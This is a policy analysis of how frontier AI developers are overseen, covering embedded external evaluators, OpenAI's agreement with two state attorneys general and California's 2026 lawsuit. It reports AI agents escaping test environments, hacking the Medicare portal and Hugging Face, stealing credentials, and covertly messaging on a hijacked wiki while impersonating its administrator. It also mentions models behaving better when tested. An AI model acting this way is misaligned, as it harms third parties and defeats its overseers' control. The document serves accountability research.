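The FTC already knew how to write stronger terms. Its 2014 settlement with Consumer Portfolio Services, a car loan company, gave agency staff access to the monitor's employees and working papers. The 2019 Facebook order went some way in the same direction:

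- The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what management asserts.
- The FTC approves Facebook's choice of assessor and can have the assessor removed.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor, who also reports every quarter to the board's privacy committee.

Facebook still pays the assessor who checks its compliance with its 2019 privacy settlement with the FTC. EPIC complained that the settlement required no meaningful change to the business practices that violated privacy, but the checking seems to have improved. Earlier assessors had reported no problems, but the FTC's 2023 allegations against Meta drew on gaps that the new assessor had found. The FTC then failed to turn those findings into new terms, so Meta's users have gained little from them.

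### Why frontier developers are harder to check

A Facebook user could at least discover that an app had obtained a friend's details, but much of what governments want to know about frontier developers happens before anyone outside the company can use the model.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external testing is meaningful only if evaluators are embedded in the developer. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a model can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Testing the finished model reveals little about those procedures or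 the model's earlier behaviour. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

Few people outside the developers have the skills to check whether a promise has been kept, and those who do often know the people they would be checking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR from this work. A regulator that applied those rules strictly might find hardly anyone eligible.

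### The Medicare portal breach

A developer may not know what its own model has done. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

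Documents released by the Australian government in November allow a fairly exact timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
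| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of it | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. In July, the company learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and it found the breach while searching billions of past training and evaluation runs for other victims. Without the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might never have found it.

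The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and had not told the victim. It then emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody in the government read the email for almost 36 hours, and senior officials did not hear of it for nine days. A law requiring companies to report a breach within, say, three days of discovering it would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54.

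The first report was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, OpenAI issued a statement later that month that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI also disclosed activity on three other Australian government sites. On one, its agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed individual medical records on any of the sites.

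OpenAI apologised. As well as the monitoring that Jason Kwon described to parliament, it added network restrictions and controls to block live internet access. Australia has no inspector who could check these changes.

The late report may not have been an isolated lapse. OpenAI agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki to swap messages about their tasks, and in May they began imitating its administrator. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public in September.

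### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how Anthropic trains its models. Amodei compared this to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September.

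Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received workspace and company equipment. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Team and duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, non-public data and interviews with staff | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions, which METR may disclose |
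| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; selected safety tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

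OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring as well. Goodfire studies how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

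#### METR's first findings

METR published its first results from Anthropic on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

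METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety concern as well as a commercial one. But readers can't check most of the reasoning, so they have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

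METR used its freedom to question Anthropic's judgement. It reviewed a private version of the company's August risk report and agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). PwC expressed no comparable public doubt in its assessments of Facebook.

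#### The narrower terms at OpenAI

The evaluators at OpenAI will see less than Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant it more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

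Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

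This last rule could matter a great deal. An employee who tells an evaluator about a skipped safety test is close to being a whistleblower, and OpenAI would learn of the conversation when Apollo asked it to confirm the claim. But casual remarks are often wrong, and a company has a fair interest in correcting them before publication.

OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It sees outside assessors as a protection against a company simply confirming what it already believes. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI published in September also give it time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay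 so that attackers can't exploit an unrepaired flaw, but the public may then learn of a danger only after it has passed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a related reason for using outside evaluators. The company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine that information and tell the public what they conclude.

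#### Compared with a monitor appointed by a court

A company may dislike a court-appointed monitor as much as a critical evaluator, but it can't dismiss the monitor. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and appointed a lawyer to review its antitrust compliance at Apple's expense. Apple objected to the lawyer's fees and his demands for interviews with senior executives, and tried to have him disqualified. The judge refused, and an appeals court upheld that decision.

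Gyges objected to comparing METR with bank supervisors because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR answers to no regulator and can't order Anthropic to do anything. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce end within months unless the company agrees to extend them.

An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may also hold back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admits that its need for good relations with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI influenced its process in an earlier exercise with them and how hard it resisted redactions.

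The voluntary arrangements do have advantages in speed and expertise. A court usually appoints a monitor only after a lawsuit, which can take years, whereas METR was working inside Anthropic within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. A judge might also choose a lawyer who would need months to learn what METR's staff already know. A regulator could combine the two approaches by writing an evaluator's access into an undertaking, so that the company could not withdraw it without breaking a binding promise.

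For now, nobody outside the companies is entitled to see the evaluators' full findings. Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The committee is meant to be independent of the company's management, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

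## What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

In an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI promised to keep its Safety and Security Committee in the OpenAI Foundation rather than in the company that builds the models. The agreement is the closest any frontier developer has come to a negotiated safety undertaking. It faced a hard test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. In November, California sued OpenAI over that and similar incidents.

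### Why OpenAI had to negotiate

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and put the business under a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education.

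Charity law was an obstacle to OpenAI's restructuring. California's attorney general supervises nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are registered. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case formally means everyone. Either office could have opposed the restructuring in court, and a long lawsuit would have been awkward while OpenAI was raising money from investors.

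Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. That account comes from Jennings's own department, and others were also pressing OpenAI, including Elon Musk, who was suing it. But OpenAI needed a promise not to object, which only the attorneys general could give. Their influence is also easier to see than in most settlements, because OpenAI had published its original plan five months before dropping it.

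The two states gave that promise on 27 and 28 October 2025, in return for about 20 commitments. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had fought the original plan, calls the result a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It gave up its rights to receive all profits above a cap and to decide what happens to AGI once OpenAI has built it. In exchange, it received a 26 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion.

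The attorneys general had the most leverage before they signed, because blocking a restructuring is much easier than reversing one after investors have bought shares relying on it. Since then, their influence has depended mainly on the written terms and their general powers over charities.

### The main terms

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 clauses. Delaware's terms are nearly the same.

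| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | Hardly, because it concerns their reasons |
| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can in effect approve or refuse the company's actions on safety and security | No; only the attorney general receives the contract |
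| 11 | The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Only if someone reveals it |
| 14 | Within a year, one more director besides the committee's chair serves on the nonprofit's board alone | Yes |
| 17 | The company reports publicly, at least once a year, on progress towards the mission | Yes |
| 18 | Nonprofit directors are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives every quarter | No |
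| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a headquarters outside California | Partly |
| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes | Yes |

Clause 8 is the most ambitious, since it removes the balancing that directors of a public benefit corporation normally do. It is also very hard to enforce, because whether a director has broken it depends on their motive. Voting to release a model early because a rival is about to launch breaks the clause, but casting the same vote in the belief that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead does not. A director who was thinking of the share price would have a strong incentive to give the second reason.

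Even a director who considers only the nonprofit's interests has some financial reason to favour speed. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. The group worries that this could bias the committee's release decisions.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive. The committee takes its powers from a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has not published. Clause 11 explicitly allows the committee to stop releases, but a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Clause 9 covers "model development", and a pause in testing could presumably count as one of the safeguards the committee may require, though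 a court might have to decide whether it does.

Much of the memorandum commits OpenAI to what it was already doing. The committee's right of approval must be "consistent with current practice", and clause 12 says OpenAI "will continue" to reduce risks to teenagers. Polo and Rey's model predicts such minimal offers, but these clauses still have some value. Under the 2024 plan, the company could have ended these practices at any time, whereas now the nonprofit must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority.

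The company also has to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. A lawyer in Jennings's office described the Charter as one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. A judge could easily find that OpenAI had complied by keeping the Charter on its website.

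### What the agreement leaves out

OpenAI faces no stated penalty for breaking any of these promises. If it broke one, the attorney general would have to sue, prove the breach and ask the judge for a suitable order. The memorandum therefore falls between an informal agreement and a consent judgment, under which a first breach could put the company in contempt.

The agreement has no monitor either. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice. California could charge OpenAI for an expert to review a merger, but not for one to inspect the isolated environments where OpenAI tests dangerous models. The duty to give notice also mainly covers corporate matters. OpenAI must tell the state three weeks before it agrees to move its headquarters, but it has no specific duty to tell the state that one of its models has attacked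 somebody.

"Safety and security" is not defined, although the directors' duty and the committee's right of approval both depend on it. Clause 8 comes closest by counting everything the committee does as a safety and security matter, but this is circular because the committee's right of approval covers only safety and security matters. A decision about how closely to monitor an experimental model would surely qualify. A military contract, or the choice to train a cheaper model whose reasoning is harder to follow, might or might not. The contract between the nonprofit and the company may be clearer, but OpenAI has not published it.

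The memorandum also has no end date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. It could therefore last longer than the FTC's 20-year orders, but a future attorney general could release OpenAI without asking a judge, much as a new FTC majority released Rytr.

The attorneys general still have their ordinary powers over charities. They could take action against the nonprofit's directors if, for example, the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* warns that the attorneys general may have authority over a nonprofit too weak to carry out their decisions. The overlap between the boards makes this a real danger. When the deal took effect, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so a nonprofit that overruled the company would mostly have been overruling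 its own directors. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, which could discourage directors from putting the mission first too often.

### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, that many of its requests for more information had also caused delays, and that the company had not resisted. This is stronger evidence than a policy document or a press statement because Kolter was testifying in court and a delayed release costs a developer money.

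The testimony does not show that the agreement caused the delays. Kolter did not name the models or explain why they were delayed, and the committee had its powers before October 2025, so it might have made the same requests without the agreement. If a company never resists such requests, it may take safety seriously, or its committee may request only what management can easily accept. The memorandum probably helped by preserving the committee's ability to make these requests.

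Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026 and could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five of them. Four of those concern corporate form, such as the location of the headquarters and the nonprofit's voting shares. The fifth is the committee's power to halt releases, for which the evidence is Kolter's testimony. The group presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken and the remaining four as partly kept, uncertain or not yet due.

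| Potentially broken commitment | The group's reason |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security (8) | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs (13) | No sign of any staff who help the nonprofit to oversee the company |
| Most of the company's directors are independent (15) | Many of them have business ties to OpenAI, for instance as heads of large customers |

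The group's members did not allege a clear breach, which is significant because they opposed the restructuring and would have had every reason to publicise one. More than half of the ratings in their tally are presumptions or open questions, which shows how little the public can verify.

Staffing may be the most serious weakness. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Those who have joined since then work on grants and general operations, and in September the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If Taylor meant this literally, his testimony is hard to reconcile with a deal whose central safety promise is that the nonprofit oversees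 the company. Under clause 13 the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what resources it reasonably needs, so if it has too few staff, it may not have asked for more.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain assembled most of this sequence from those accounts.

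| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised board; a team noticed that month but did not grasp what it meant |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI erased the message board as a side effect of repairing it |
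| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| A weekend in July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The agents copied private code and stole some of Hugging Face's internal credentials. They also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI normally uses software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but has acknowledged that the software did not run on these tests. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its own models were behind the attack, and that by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

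OpenAI could have prevented the attack at several points, most obviously on 27 June and 7 July. But clause 8 binds directors, and nothing published suggests that a director made the decision on either date. Engineers and security staff decide every day how to run a test and whether to stop it, and a director can comply with clause 8 without ever hearing of those decisions.

It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, its right of approval was of no use, because it could not respond to escapes it did not know about. If the committee did know and let the tests continue, the attorneys general would want to know why. Either way, the attack does not prove that OpenAI broke the agreement, which mostly settles who has authority over safety and does not promise a particular level of safety. Facebook's 2019 order similarly emphasized committees, but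 it also required the company to report incidents and pay an outside assessor.

Not For Private Gain acknowledges that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scale, sophistication and effects.

OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. On 18 August the company announced new safeguards and slowed its training while it put them in place, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. A pause like that is expensive for a frontier developer, and if the committee had demanded it, that would be strong evidence that the agreement works. But OpenAI had reason enough to slow down without prompting from the nonprofit, because it faced a public scandal and thought its new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

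### Duties that fell due within a year

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, so OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. The two new directors it appointed in July joined both boards, so they did not count toward the requirement. On 9 September it found a candidate, Paul Christiano, an influential researcher on keeping AI under human control. Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), he did not join the company's board.

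That satisfies Delaware, which asked for at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. California's clause 14 instead refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board. If it means anyone on the nonprofit's board at the deadline, he counts. The second reading is more natural because OpenAI had a year to comply, but the first would have reduced the number of people on both boards, which Christiano's arrival did not.

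A specialist is probably more useful to the committee than an existing director reassigned to it. Christiano wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. Few companies appoint directors who publish such views about them. The deadline may have prompted the appointment, but OpenAI also badly needed credibility on safety, having admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack seven weeks earlier.

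It is less certain whether OpenAI has complied with the annual report requirement. It had published no report by early September, and it is unclear whether one appeared before the agreement's first anniversary. The clause sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it had until the end of 2026. The clause also requires the report to cover only progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain how it interprets "safety and security", when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could probably comply without including any of that.

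### California's lawsuit

Bonta had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. A coalition of attorneys general also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

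The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about it. OpenAI had assured people that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

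The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. (Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the state's press release says "at least 80".) The state further alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents and answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outside parties.

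OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It has a point about the other labs, and it did publish far more about Hugging Face than most companies involved in a hack would. But the subpoena covers 80 incidents, and a report on one attack does not answer it. No judge has yet ruled on the allegations.

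#### Why California did not rely on the agreement

California brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Neither claim depends on the memorandum. The state could bring them because clause 23 preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

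Bonta had good reasons to use the Unfair Competition Law instead of his own agreement with OpenAI. To win under clause 8, he would have to show what directors were thinking when they made a safety decision, and the directors may not have made the decisions that mattered. He would also have to persuade a judge of what "safety and security" means. Even if he won, the memorandum specifies no sum that the state would be owed. The Unfair Competition Law provides for penalties, and to prove deception the state can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what its engineers did.

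OpenAI may also have kept every promise in the memorandum, in which case there was nothing to enforce. Or Bonta may be saving the agreement for a separate claim, which he could bring in the same court. But whichever explanation is right, the agreement did little for California in the first serious dispute. It did not prevent the attack, which Hugging Face detected before OpenAI or the state did. OpenAI had also promised in clause 18 to provide "timely information about its operations" through regular meetings. If the state's account is accurate, it learned so little about the 80 incidents from those meetings that it needed subpoenas, and then a lawsuit.

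OpenAI's general assurances to the public proved more useful to the state than the promises it had negotiated with the company. Unfortunately, other developers' lawyers may conclude that their clients should make fewer public assurances.

California sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, so the nonprofit is a defendant in a case about conduct it was supposed to oversee. This gives its directors a personal interest in questioning the company more closely in future. It also puts the attorney general in a slightly awkward position, because any penalty the Foundation pays comes out of charitable assets that his office has a duty to protect.

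#### What the penalties could add up to

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the maximum is $200,000 each for the company and the Foundation, or $400,000 together. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about that much every ten minutes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's stake at the end of 2025 at more than 400,000 times the combined maximum.

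How a court would count violations is an open question, and the answer could change the total enormously.

| If one violation is | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | about 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action those agents took | about 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each person misled about the safeguards (illustrative) | 1 million | $5 billion |

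The last line is plausible, because part of the case is about statements that OpenAI made to the public, and the states' demand against Meta was far larger. But a judge would probably hesitate to impose billions for assurances that most users never read. A developer would have to plan for a penalty anywhere from negligible to a serious loss.

The other remedies are therefore likely to matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. Like deleting a model, taking the profits would reduce what the company gains from an offence, but the amount of profit would be hard to prove. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and not on sale, so the state would have to trace later revenue to tests that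 OpenAI ran too quickly or too cheaply.

An injunction avoids that calculation and could cover the testing of unreleased models, which the memorandum hardly addresses. To be of much use, it would have to be specific, because an order to monitor models "adequately" would invite an argument about what is adequate. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. A judge might accept that as adequate, or might want a person on duty who can shut a test down.

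OpenAI was also facing suits from at least eight other states over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users, so it had reason to settle with at least one state. In a consent judgment, California could get the terms it did not obtain in 2025: a deadline for reporting escapes, an outside monitor with access to unreleased models, and a clear statement of which tests OpenAI must stop and when. Bonta's office had negotiated deadlines, error rates and an independent auditor with Meta three months earlier. But it got those terms in the middle of a trial, while its case against OpenAI was less than three weeks old in early December.

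## Safety promises and the laws that attach penalties to them

Before California negotiated with OpenAI, the company and most of its rivals had made many similar safety promises in public, but no regulator could enforce them. Since January 2026 California has been able to penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to control the risks of their models.

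### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangers, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024.

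Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores.

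The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over 50 per cent. These are the least reliable scores in the study, because describing defences in detail helps attackers and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also point out that some of the companies largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

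The study therefore measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security scores badly if it publishes little about it, and a thorough test earns the same point as a cursory one. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had hired outside experts to probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to make clear what they would not have done otherwise.

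The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, so a developer slightly behind the leaders could release a new model that the promises didn't cover. The September version instead compared new models with each company's own best model.

### Seoul and the promise to stop

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks shortly before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably prompted them to write one. xAI had a draft ready in time but did not finish it until August 2025. In March 2025 METR counted 12 developers with a published framework.

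The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to hold back more capable models until it had safeguards to match. Some evidence suggests that the policy affected its conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and against misuse for biological and chemical weapons. No regulator had asked for these protections, but Anthropic added them because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

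In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports, but it would now delay a model only in narrower circumstances, chiefly if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued mainly that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It added that no company could meet some of the old policy's security requirements alone, and that tests were too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold.

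Critics replied that a promise to stop is worth little if the company withdraws it when stopping becomes expensive. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a company whose rivals keep going.

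Anthropic's argument resembles the case for making part of Meta's settlement depend on its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. But a joint voluntary pause would have the same weakness, because any company could leave. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI. Rost considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest by design, but includes them because they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems.

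### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale only a few developers have reached. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its thresholds, protects its model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it uses internally. But the law leaves the content mostly to the company, so a framework with high thresholds and few firm commitments can comply.

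The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, and it may not punish employees who raise concerns about that risk.

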